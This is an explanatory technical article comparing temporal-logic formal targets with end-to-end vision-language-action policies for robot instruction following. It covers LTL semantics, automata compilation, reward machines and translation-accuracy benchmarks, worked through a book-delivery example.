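# Temporal logic targets and end-to-end policies for following instructions

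## What are the two ways of turning an instruction into behaviour?

Instruction following is the problem of getting an agent, such as a household robot, to do what a person asks in ordinary language. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet. Engineers have two main ways of turning an instruction into a policy. They can translate the instruction into a formal target, an explicit goal in a language with exact semantics, and use a planner to find behaviour that meets it. Or they can train an end-to-end policy, a neural network that takes in the instruction and camera images and outputs actions, with no separate statement of the goal.

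Formal targets are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL is attractive for robotics because a person can inspect a formula before the robot moves and check the robot's conduct against it afterwards. The objection is that a person or a program has to write the formula and can get it wrong, and that language models now interpret plain sentences so well that this extra step may no longer be worthwhile.

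### Traces and operators

An LTL formula describes a sequence of moments. It is built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and each of these is either true or false at each moment. A run of the robot produces a trace, which lists in order the set of propositions true at each moment. A formula is either true or false on a given trace.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) links the world to the logic with a labelling function, which assigns to each state of the system the propositions that hold in it. Building that function for actual rooms, objects and sensors is called grounding. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, separates the name of a condition from the evaluator that connects it to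 geometry or sensor data. The logic uses only the name, so the evaluator determines whether a robot standing in the doorway counts as "in the kitchen".

Four operators matter most. Each trace in the table shows three moments, and the last one repeats forever because standard LTL uses infinite traces.

| Formula | Plain reading | A trace on which it is true | A trace on which it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
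| `F book_on_sofa` (eventually) | The book is on the sofa at some moment, now or later | table, hand, sofa | table, hand, hand |
| `G NOT in_kitchen` (always) | The robot is outside the kitchen at every moment | hall, lounge, hall | hall, kitchen, hall |
| `NOT in_kitchen U floor_dry` (until) | The floor is dry at some moment, and the robot is outside the kitchen at every moment before that | hall (wet), hall (wet), kitchen (dry) | hall (wet), hall (wet), hall (wet) |
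| `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry` (weak until) | The same, except that the floor may stay wet for ever, provided the robot then stays out for ever | hall (wet), hall (wet), hall (wet) | hall (wet), kitchen (wet), hall (dry) |

The operators F, G and W can all be defined from U. The formula `p U q` is true at moment t if q is true at some moment j, at t or later, and p is true at every moment from t up to but not including j. Then `F p` is short for `true U p`, `G p` is short for `NOT F NOT p`, and `p W q` is short for `(p U q) OR G p`. All four operators describe the order of events but not durations in seconds.

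Real errands end, so many authors evaluate the same formulas on finite traces. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) does so with LTLf, a variant of LTL with the same syntax. On a finite trace, U and W differ only at the final step, as *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) points out. If the run stops with the floor still wet and the robot still outside, it satisfies W but not U. Some participants in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread LTL, took U to mean W.

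### The red book

Take the instruction "Bring the red book to the sofa, and keep out of the kitchen until the floor is dry." One translation is:

`F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa) AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)`

The first half means that the robot is holding the book at some moment, and that the book is on the sofa at that moment or later. The second half means that the robot stays out of the kitchen until the floor is dry, or forever if the floor never dries. The AND requires both.

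Suppose the robot starts in the hall with the floor wet, picks the book up from a table in the study, carries it to the lounge and puts it on the sofa. In the trace, nothing is true at the first step, `holding_book` is true at the next two, and `book_on_sofa` is true at the last. The formula is true on this trace, although the floor never dried. If the robot had carried the book through the wet kitchen, the first half of the formula would still be true, but the second half would be false, and nothing the robot did later could change that. If the book has not reached the sofa yet, however, the first half can still become true later.

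Both halves resemble patterns in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), which derives a catalogue of 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements collected from the robotics literature. The first half follows "sequenced visit", in which one location must be visited after another. The second resembles "past avoidance", which the paper writes with the strong U. The book example needs W instead, because the floor may never dry and the robot has no way to dry it. With U, the robot would fail if the floor stayed wet, even if it delivered the book and stayed out of the kitchen all day.

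The formula also allows and requires things the speaker may not expect. Quartey examines the same shape in `F(k AND F f)`, a visit to the kitchen followed by one to the fridge, and notes that it permits an earlier fridge visit and lets both conditions come true at the same moment. Similarly, the robot can put the book on the sofa and then take it away, and the first half of the formula stays true. If the book is already on the sofa when the person speaks, the robot must still take hold of it to satisfy the formula, which is pointless. The kitchen rule lapses permanently the first time the floor is dry, even if someone mops again ten minutes later. The word "red" is absorbed into the proposition `holding_book`, so checking that the robot has picked the right book depends entirely on how that proposition is grounded.

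`floor_dry` also causes a problem if the robot cannot sense moisture. Planners usually treat any fact missing from their description of the world as false, and Quartey warns against confusing this convention with the robot's failure to perceive something. Under the convention, the robot would always take the floor to be wet. W would then require it to stay out of the kitchen forever, and every check of the formula would still pass.

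### From sentence to action with nothing in between

An end-to-end policy handles the same instruction as a single function. At each step it takes the current observation and the sentence, and it returns an action:

`action = policy(observation, "Bring the red book to the sofa, and ...")`

The leading examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a typical VLA as having a vision encoder that extracts features from images, a language-model backbone that combines those features with the text, and a decoder that turns the result into control signals. Developers train VLAs largely on recorded demonstrations that pair images and actions with an instruction.

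Quartey describes both approaches using almost the same errand, moving a red book from a table to a sofa. In planning, each action has preconditions and expected effects. Picking up the book requires an empty gripper and a book within reach, and it makes `holding_book` true. A planner searches for a sequence in which each action's effects satisfy the next one's preconditions: approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa, place the book. If the person adds a vase to the request, the planner can rearrange the same action models without a new stored procedure. In learning, an expert demonstrates the errand many times, and the policy learns which movements go with which views of the scene. The policy can correct its reach while moving. But it need not represent "holding the book" in a form that another program could read, and whether it can handle the vase depends on what its training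 covered.

### The range between the two

Few systems are purely one kind or the other. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) arranges them along a spectrum from symbols, with much structure fixed by hand, to embeddings, the high-dimensional vectors that neural networks compute with. Near the symbolic end, Lang2LTL uses language models to translate navigation commands into LTL and link the propositions to landmarks on a map. LLM+P uses a language model to write the problem in PDDL, a planning language that lists objects, facts and a goal, and passes it to a classical planner. In Code as Policies, the model writes a Python program that calls ready-made perception and control functions. In SayCan, the model picks from a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. At the embedding end, RT-2 maps images and words to the position and orientation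 of the robot's gripper.

Logic and planning goals describe how the world should be and leave the means open. Skill sequences and gripper positions describe what to do, and a reader has to infer the purpose. The kitchen rule shows how much hangs on this:

| Target | The book errand in that form | Where the kitchen rule goes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The LTL formula above | The second half of the formula |
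| Planning language | `(on red_book sofa)` as the goal | Outside the final goal; a designer could make a dry floor a condition of entering |
| Code | `pick_up(red_book)`, then `place_on(sofa)` | A test that the program has to run before it plans a route |
| Predefined skills | Find the book, pick it up, go to the sofa, put it down | Left to the language model that chooses the next skill |
| Direct action | A gripper position for each control step | In the network's weights, if anywhere |

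Cohen and colleagues class eight of the 18 systems they tabulate as formal, six as end-to-end and four as passing through an intermediate step, such as a generated picture of the subgoal. Even within these classes, systems often mix the approaches. Two of the six end-to-end systems, PaLM-E and VIMA, output predefined skills. SayCan has a hand-written menu of skills, but the skills are neural networks. RT-2 relies on conventional software to work out the joint angles that bring the gripper to the chosen position.

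Both approaches combine learned and hand-designed parts for practical reasons. Nobody can write down by hand which pixels make a red book, so the formal systems use learned models to translate the sentence and find the objects. Learning everything from pixels to motor torques takes more robot data than most laboratories have, so the learned systems use discrete actions and standard modules for mapping and control. Each of these modules reduces what the network has to learn, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it also limits what the network can express. The dispute over formal targets is therefore mostly about whether an explicit goal should come between the sentence and whatever produces the movement.

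### What "auditable" can mean

People who favour an explicit goal often call it auditable. Auditability involves three separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two.

Validation means checking whether the formula matches what the person meant. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 description of this as checking whether the engineers are "building the right product". Menghi and colleagues give the example "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not specify an order. If the person meant the kitchen first, an expert might write `F(kitchen AND F office)`, but that formula also allows the robot to visit the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. Ruling that out takes an extra clause, `NOT office U kitchen`. Checking the robot against the shorter formula would not reveal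 the gap. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing specifications with the requests behind them, gives a software example of the same problem. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

Verification checks whether the behaviour satisfies the formula. Boehm described this as building the product right. The strength of the check depends on the method. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that software tests cover finitely many cases, while a proof covers every possible input. For a robot, a monitor can check one trace as it unfolds, and a proof can cover every trace that a model of the robot and its surroundings allows, but the proof then depends on that model. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes verification, which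 establishes the result under declared assumptions, from validation, which assesses whether the definitions capture the intended behaviour and the requested property.

A displayed goal is faithful if it actually steers the agent. (*claimcheck* uses "specification faithfulness" for the match between request and specification, which is validation.) Suppose a VLA prints the book formula while its network computes actions straight from the images. The formula may match the request perfectly, and the robot may satisfy it on every run because the kitchen door happened to be shut in all its training homes. The formula would still not be faithful, because deleting its kitchen clause or adding a clause about the bathroom would change nothing the robot did. If a planner takes the formula as input, such an edit changes the plan, though the learned skills that carry out the plan may still do something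 other than what it assumes. Quartey encounters a related problem in skills that generate movements together with predictions of their symbolic effects. He argues that accurate predictions do not by themselves show that the predictions and the movements cohere.

A robot's behaviour can be verified without a formal target in the pipeline. An engineer can write the book formula, attach a monitor to an end-to-end robot and check every trace against the formula, even though the network never received it. If the system instead translates the instruction into a formula and acts on that, people can also correct the goal before the robot moves, and they have a reason to think that the goal they see is the one the robot is acting on.

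### The case for each

Those who favour translating the instruction into a formula argue that, because its semantics are exact, existing tools can check it against a model of the system, construct a controller that is correct relative to both, or produce a counterexample showing why the task cannot succeed. Cohen and colleagues add that the structure makes the learning problem smaller and so may reduce the training data needed. They also cite ISO 61508, an industrial safety standard that, on their account, requires mathematical proof of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They saw no clear path to such a proof for existing deep learning methods. A person can also read `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry` and object to it before the robot reaches the kitchen, whereas with a bare VLA the first sign of a misunderstanding may be the robot driving across the wet floor.

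Those who would leave out the formula reply that the guarantee applies only after the hard part, which is translating the instruction and grounding its propositions. Cohen and colleagues concede that no known formal language can capture all of English, and that grounding propositions in noisy, partial perception remains a key difficulty. Translation also still fails. In tests by Schön and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 97.2% of commands to a mine rover, but for only 74.0% of sentences in a set built around nested formulas. An end-to-end policy does not need this translation, and it can learn movements that are difficult to specify by hand. With enough data it might generalise as flexibly as language models do with text, although in 2024 Cohen and colleagues could not say where the data would come from. It also works from the whole sentence.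 A system that understands why people stay off wet floors could in principle make an exception when a child falls over in the kitchen, but a planner given only the four propositions of the book formula could not consider doing so.

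## How does the route through temporal logic work, step by step?

Turning the book errand from a sentence into behaviour takes six steps. Some are exact, meaning that a program follows fixed rules and produces the right output whenever its input is right. Others depend on a trained model or on code that an engineer wrote for the purpose.

| Step | Result for the book errand | How the system does it |
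|---|---|---|
| Replace phrases with placeholders | "Do A and then B, and avoid C until D" | Learned |
| Translate the pattern | `F(A AND F B) AND (NOT C W D)` | Learned |
| Put the referents back | `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa) AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)` | Exact substitution |
| Ground each proposition | A test for each of the four conditions | Learned detectors, or maps and code written by hand |
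| Compile to an automaton | Seven states and the moves between them | Exact |
| Produce behaviour | A walk from the study to the sofa that avoids the wet kitchen | Exact search over a model of the world, or a learned policy |

### From the sentence to a formula

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the placeholder method used by the system Lang2LTL. One example command sends a drone to the store on Main Street, but only after it has visited the bank. GPT-4 picks out the two phrases that name places, and the system replaces them with letters, which leaves "Go to A, but only after visiting B." A translation model turns this into `F A AND (NOT A U B)`. The system then replaces each letter with the map's name for that place.

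The letters make the translator's job much smaller because it needs at most ten operators and five letters, however many shops the city has. Sentences about shops can also train it to translate sentences about rooms. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 pairs of sentences and formulas, covering 47 patterns, and permuted the letters to produce 49,655 sentences.

The book errand fits this scheme less neatly because each letter in Lang2LTL stands for a place to visit or avoid, whereas `holding_book` and `book_on_sofa` are conditions the robot brings about by handling things. The instruction mentions a book and a sofa, and the translator has to work out that "bring" means holding the book and then leaving it on the sofa. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), which reuses Lang2LTL, lets a letter stand for a whole action, such as calling a support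 robot. LIMP, a system in Quartey's dissertation, has a language model write the formula twice, first over objects and then over three predicates (`near`, `pick` and `release`) that match the robot's skills. Either way, a learned model chooses the pattern, including the W that lets the robot finish while the floor is still wet, and the later steps do not change that choice.

### Tying propositions to the world

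Each phrase needs a referent, and each proposition needs a test that returns true or false at every moment. Liu and colleagues keep both in a database, where an entry has a name, a description of the landmark, and a function from the robot's state to 0 or 1. To find the referent of a phrase, the system converts the phrase and every description into vectors and takes the entry whose vector points in the most similar direction:

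`k* = argmax_k  g(r) · g(z_k) / (|g(r)| |g(z_k)|)`

Here `r` is the phrase, `z_k` is the description of entry `k`, and `g` is a language model's embedding. On 2,100 commands set in 21 cities, the system recognised phrases with 98.0% accuracy and matched them to landmarks with 98.2% accuracy. The rule always returns some entry, however poor the match. If the red book is at a neighbour's house and missing from the database, the system will still pick the entry with the closest description.

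Lang2LTL assumes that the database is already complete, including the tests. An engineer might write the test for `in_kitchen` as a few lines of code that compare the robot's position with the kitchen's outline on a map. The test for `floor_dry` would need a moisture sensor or an image classifier, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong. LIMP doesn't need a ready-made database because it searches the robot's camera images for the objects that the instruction mentions.

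### Compiling the formula

Existing software compiles formulas into automata automatically. According to *NeuroSTAR* (2026), LTL on infinite traces compiles to a Büchi automaton, while LTLf, the finite-trace version, compiles to a deterministic finite automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. The deterministic finite automaton suits tasks that end, such as errands.

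*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) defines the finite automaton as a tuple `(Q, 2^AP, q_0, δ, F)`. `Q` is the set of states, `2^AP` contains every possible set of true propositions, and `q_0` is the starting state. `δ` maps the current state and the set of currently true propositions to the next state. Here `F` is the set of accepting states, not the operator "eventually". The automaton reads the trace one moment at a time, and the trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in an accepting state.

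For the book errand, the automaton has to record how far the delivery has got and whether the kitchen rule still applies. The delivery has three stages: the robot has never held the book (0), it has held the book (1), and the book has reached the sofa (2). At each stage the rule can be on or off, which makes six states. A seventh state, `fail`, means the robot has broken the rule.

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Accepts if the run stops here |
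|---|---|---|
| `0-on` (start) | The whole formula | No |
| `1-on` | `F book_on_sofa AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)` | No |
| `2-on` | `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry` | Yes |
| `0-off` | `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa)` | No |
| `1-off` | `F book_on_sofa` | No |
| `2-off` | Nothing | Yes |
| `fail` | Nothing can help | No |

The transitions follow from the meaning of the operators:

- Stage 0 becomes stage 1 when `holding_book` is true, and stage 1 becomes stage 2 when `book_on_sofa` is true. If both are true at the same moment, stage 0 becomes stage 2 directly. The stage never goes back, even if the robot drops the book.
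- The rule switches from on to off when `floor_dry` is true, even if the robot is in the kitchen at that moment, and it stays off. If the rule is on, `in_kitchen` is true and `floor_dry` is false, the automaton moves to `fail` and stays there.

Suppose the robot starts in the hall and picks up the book in the study. It can then reach the lounge by going back through the hall or by taking a shortcut through the kitchen, where the floor is wet.

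| Moment | True on the hall route | State | True on the kitchen route | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `0-on` | nothing | `0-on` |
| 2 | `holding_book` | `1-on` | `holding_book` | `1-on` |
| 3 | `holding_book` | `1-on` | `holding_book`, `in_kitchen` | `fail` |
| 4 | `book_on_sofa` | `2-on` | `book_on_sofa` | `fail` |

The book ends up on the sofa both times, but only the hall route satisfies the formula. If the floor had dried at moment 2, the automaton would have been in `1-off` and the short cut would not have violated the formula. Replacing W with U would change one entry in the table of states, so that `2-on` would no longer accept.

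`2-on` accepts only if the run ends there. A robot that delivers the book and then enters the wet kitchen ends in `fail`. The formula does not specify when the errand is over, so somebody has to decide that.

Exact compilation can also produce a very large deterministic automaton. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), its size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The number of states grows quickly even in milder cases. If the robot had to bring ten objects in any order under the same kitchen rule, each object would need its own three stages, and the automaton would have 3^10 × 2 + 1 = 118,099 states.

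### Searching for a plan

A planner chooses the robot's actions by combining the automaton with a model of the world that gives the result of each action. It pairs world states with automaton states and searches for a path from the starting pair to one whose automaton state is accepting. Suppose the robot can be in any of four rooms, the book can be on its table, in the gripper or on the sofa, and the floor can be wet or dry. That makes 24 world states and, with seven automaton states, at most 168 pairs.

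Once the robot is in the study with the book in its gripper, the automaton is in `1-on`. Moving to the kitchen leads to `fail`, and no path leads out of `fail`, so the planner drops that branch. Moving to the hall keeps the automaton in `1-on`, and placing the book on the sofa then leads to `2-on`. An exhaustive search will find such a path if the model contains one. Whether the path works on the real robot depends on how accurate the model is, for example about whether the gripper will keep hold of the book.

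Liu and colleagues plan over a product of this kind. They model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action can have several outcomes with given probabilities. LIMP applies the idea to geometry. For a chosen transition of the automaton, it marks each position on the map as advancing the task, breaking a rule or changing nothing.

### Learning from a reward machine

Often there is no good model of what each action does. The robot can then use reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward, and an automaton can supply that reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) introduces this kind of automaton on the grounds that people usually have to program the reward function anyway, so the learning algorithm may as well have access to its structure.

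*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) defines a reward machine as a tuple `(U, P, δ_u, δ_r, u_0, u_A, u_R)`. `U` is the set of machine states, `P` the set of atomic propositions and `u_0` the starting state. `δ_u` gives the next state, as `δ` does in the finite automaton. `δ_r(u, u')` is the reward for moving from `u` to `u'`. The optional states `u_A` and `u_R` stand for success and failure, and reaching either ends the episode.

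For the book errand, an engineer might set a reward of 0.1 for moving from stage 0 to stage 1, 1 for reaching stage 2, and −1 for `fail`. The hall route then receives rewards of 0, 0.1, 0 and 1. The kitchen route receives 0, 0.1 and −1, and the episode stops. Compilation supplies the states and transitions, but a person or a model has to choose the rewards. Ending the episode on delivery also merges `2-on` and `2-off` into a single success state, so the kitchen rule no longer applies once the book is on the sofa.

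Standard reinforcement learning needs a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The kitchen rule breaks this condition. Suppose the floor dries at noon and someone mops it again at one o'clock. A robot that enters the wet kitchen at eleven breaks the rule, but a robot that enters at two does not, because the rule lapsed at noon. Both robots may see the same wet floor, so no function of the current view can reward both correctly.

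The machine state carries the missing history. It is `1-off` for the robot at two o'clock and `1-on` for the robot at eleven. If the learner treats the pair `(s, u)` of world state and machine state as its state, the reward becomes

`r((s, u), a, (s', u')) = δ_r(u, u')`, with `u' = δ_u(u, L(s'))`

where `L` is the labelling function that lists the propositions true in `s'`. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next one, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The policy also takes the pair as input, so it can learn to avoid the wet kitchen in `1-on` and cross it in `1-off`. Toro Icarte and Klassen get further use out of the visible structure: the program can work out what a movement would have earned in every other machine state, and the learner can train on those cases too.

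### When a language model writes the machine

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The model writes the automaton and its rewards, Python functions that detect the events, and a short text description of each state. The policy receives an embedding of that description, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one. A second model criticises each draft, or a person can do so instead. Because this method skips the temporal logic formula, the transitions are the language model's guess about the task, not the result of an exact compilation.

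In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys and locked doors, the agent normally earns a reward only at the goal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the machine. They also tested DQN with a curiosity bonus, and ReAct, a language-model agent that reasons in text as it acts. On the three hardest tasks, DQN with the machine came close to the maximum reward, while the others made no progress. In Craftium, a world resembling Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. The learning algorithm PPO consistently completed this sequence with the machine and made almost no progress without it. Success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World also rose in most cases.

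These results are learning curves averaged over only three runs, and the agents in the main comparisons received no intermediate reward designed for the task. They are good evidence that rewarding an agent for completing stages of a long task helps. They don't show whether organizing the stages as an automaton matters, since a carefully shaped ordinary reward might work as well.

GPT-4o also needed help on some tasks. In one MiniGrid task, its machine had no transition for an agent that picks up a key and then drops it, until a person pointed this out. In another, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested a reward for each new room. On Meta-World, the arm learned to grasp the object and stop there, so a person rescaled the rewards. No one had to intervene for Craftium.

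If the machine ignored dropped keys, an agent could keep picking up the key and dropping it, collecting 0.1 each time. The corrected machine prevents this by subtracting 0.1 when the agent drops the key. Creus Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that the best policy for the machine is also best for the original task if no loop in the machine gives a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect before finishing. The book machine has no such loop because it never returns to an earlier stage.

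### When the labels come from a camera

The event detectors in ARM-FM are programs that use the simulator's code, which isn't available to a robot in a house. Parac and Ardon replace the detectors with a vision-language model (VLM), a model that answers questions about images, and use it to label each image with the propositions that appear to hold. A single mistake can have a lasting effect, since a false report of `book_on_sofa` would mark the errand as finished.

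RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for every machine state. After each label, the new probability of a state `u'` is proportional to

`Σ_u belief(u) × C[u, u', label]`

where `C` is the probability of moving from `u` to `u'` and seeing that label. Suppose the machine is certainly in `1-on` and the VLM reports the book on the sofa. Suppose also that the book arrives at only 5% of such moments, and that the VLM reports it 90% of the time when it is there and 5% of the time when it is not. A true report then has probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and a false one 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the chance that the book has arrived is about 49%. The agent receives the change in its expected total reward, which here is 0.49 instead of 1.

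Parac and Ardon tested this on a grid world (GeoGrid), a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window and locks (OGBench-Scene), and a 3D world where the agent collects objects (MiniWorld-Pickup). They trained policies from recorded data and compared them with three methods that use no reward machine. One imitates the recorded behaviour, one uses a VLM to estimate progress on the whole task, and one uses a VLM to check whether the whole task is complete. These policies had a recurrent network as memory where finished steps leave no visible sign. The table gives success rates for six of the twelve tasks, averaged over five runs.

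| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: visit red, blue, then green, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arm: open the drawer and the window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Arm: close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3D world: collect three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
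| 3D world: collect a ball, a box, then another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The closing and locking task shows how much poor grounding lowers the success rate. The VLM is at its least accurate when it has to judge whether the drawer and the window are shut, and none of the other tasks depends on that judgement. Success nearly doubles with perfect labels and falls to 0.16 when the VLM's labels are assumed to be correct.

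Experts, not a language model, wrote the propositions and machines used to train the policies in these tests. Parac and Ardon tested the language model's machines separately. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine behaved like the expert's on every trace; the other six were malformed. They also estimated the VLM's error rates from a small set of labelled recordings, so some manual labelling is still needed. The experiments therefore support each part of the pipeline, but they did not test the whole pipeline from sentence to behaviour.

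### One policy for many formulas

A policy trained on the book machine can do little besides the book errand. To follow new instructions without further training, a policy can take the formula as an input. *LTL2Action* (2021) samples a new formula for every training episode and rewrites it as the agent makes progress, so the formula always specifies what remains to be done. Once the robot has held the book, `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa)` becomes `F book_on_sofa`. These rewritten formulas appear in the table of automaton states, and they make the reward Markovian for the same reason as the automaton states do.

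The rewriting is exact, but the policy that reads the rewritten formula is learned. As *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes it, a neural network encodes the formula's syntax tree, and the agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when the formula has reduced to "true". In the book errand, `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry` remains after the delivery and reduces to "true" only if the floor dries, so a robot that did everything right would receive no reward if the floor stayed wet.

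Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) object in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that a policy of this kind must also learn from experience what "until" and the other operators mean. Their system, StructLTL, first compiles the formula to a Büchi automaton and lists the paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each step on a path becomes a pair of Boolean formulas, one to achieve and one to avoid. In `1-on`, the pair would essentially be `book_on_sofa` and `in_kitchen AND NOT floor_dry`. The network takes both the current pair and the later ones as input, because the way an agent reaches one goal can make the next impossible. If there are several paths, the system uses a learned estimate of success to pick one.

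The tests of StructLTL used two simulated worlds. In one, a robot drives between coloured zones, and the green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. In the other, an agent carries crates and vases around a warehouse. Over 18 tasks that can be finished, each with ten training runs of 512 episodes, StructLTL succeeded between 80% and 99% of the time. One task was to pick up a crate and take it to region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 67% for DeepLTL (an earlier automaton-based method), 41% for LTL2Action, and 6% for a version of GenZ-LTL (which attends to one subgoal at a time).

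The same version of GenZ-LTL beat StructLTL by 93% to 80% on one warehouse task. In the zone world, when GenZ-LTL with observations simplified by hand succeeded, it took fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight tasks. StructLTL's clearest advantage was on new combinations of conditions. After training on at most two conditions joined by AND, it succeeded on 77% to 97% of episodes in tasks that joined three, while DeepLTL succeeded on 4% to 78%.

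A policy that reads the formula directly lacks the planner's guarantee. The automaton still determines exactly whether a trace satisfies the formula, but the network that produces the trace sometimes fails, even in small simulated worlds. Jackermeier and colleagues also gave the network the true labels throughout, so their figures exclude the errors that would come from inferring labels from camera images.

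## How often does the formula say what the person meant?

The compiler, the planner and the learned policy don't check whether the formula matches the instruction, so a robot can follow a wrong formula correctly and still do the wrong task. Published accuracy figures for translating instructions into formulas range from about 20% to above 99%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a correct translation and how much of the work they did for the translator beforehand.

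### Marking a translation

Researchers usually compare a translation with a reference formula supplied by an expert or a template. Exact match requires the same text, so it rejects a correct formula that is written differently. Logical equivalence requires the two formulas to be true on exactly the same traces, and a program can check this by searching for a trace on which only one of them is true. Researchers can also check whether the translation gives the right verdicts on a few sample traces.

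Some papers give partial credit for inexact matches by counting the tokens (operators, names and brackets) that agree position by position. The formula for the book errand, `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa) AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)`, has 14 tokens. Suppose a tester also has two sample traces. In the good one, the robot takes the hall route and the floor dries just as the book reaches the sofa. In the bad one, the robot carries the book through the wet kitchen. None of the translations below matches the formula exactly.

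| Change to the book formula | Matching tokens | Equivalent | Right on both traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the kitchen rule before the delivery | 2 of 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Replace W by U | 13 of 14 | No | Yes |
| Start with `F holding_book AND F book_on_sofa` | 1 of 14 | No | Yes |
| Leave out the kitchen rule | 7 of 14 | No | No |

The switch to U adds a requirement that the floor dry, but it barely changes the token score. The sample traces don't expose the difference either, because the floor does dry in the good one. A tester could have caught it with a hall route where the floor was still wet. The change of order in the first row is harmless, yet it gets one of the worst token scores.

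Papers also use the same name for different measures. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "formula accuracy" for the share of tokens that match the reference. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of whole formulas that match, regardless of the order of the parts joined by an AND. A score of 70% in *ClarifySTL* therefore does not mean that 70% of the formulas are right.

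### Scoring each step separately

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that reported accuracies above 90% are misleading. Most were measured on sentences whose propositions had already been replaced with placeholders, and most translators come with their own dataset, in which the correct grounding is known in advance. The older datasets are also narrow. Cleanup World, a set of commands about moving between coloured rooms, has 3,371 sentences but only four atomic propositions and 37 distinct formulas.

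Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, gives the translator a world to refer to. It has three of these, each with more than 7,300 sentences:

- In the warehouse, the robot can search for, pick up and deliver 80 kinds of object, or wait or call for help.
- At the traffic lights, the system changes lights and takes photos or videos of vehicles and pedestrians.
- In search and rescue, the robot brings aid, talks to people and avoids threats. "Avoid" is an action here, which tests whether a translator confuses it with the usual pattern `G NOT`.

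Each entry contains the sentence, a version of it with placeholders, the formula in both forms, a dictionary from placeholders to conditions in the world, a trace that satisfies the formula, and a trace that violates it. English and colleagues can therefore score four steps separately: lifting (finding the phrases that stand for propositions), translating the sentence with placeholders, grounding, and verification (here, evaluating the finished formula on the two traces).

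Of the three systems compared, NL2LTL and nl2spec prompt a general language model, while NL2TL uses a fine-tuned T5, a small model that turns one sequence of text into another. The table gives the best result for each step, in percent.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the right phrases | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translation, given the right placeholders: NL2TL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
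| Translation, given the right placeholders: nl2spec | 89.1 | 91.6 | 88.4 |
| Translation, given the right placeholders: NL2LTL | 41.6 | 40.0 | 37.4 |
| Grounding: propositions matched correctly | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding: sentences with every proposition correct | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| Verification, right on both traces: NL2TL | 54.4 | 60.8 | 46.2 |
| Verification, right on both traces: nl2spec | 34.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
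| Verification, right on both traces: NL2LTL | 35.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 |

NL2TL's score drops from perfect to about half when it has to name things in the world. Guessing each trace by coin toss would score 25% on the verification rows, so NL2LTL's warehouse result is close to chance.

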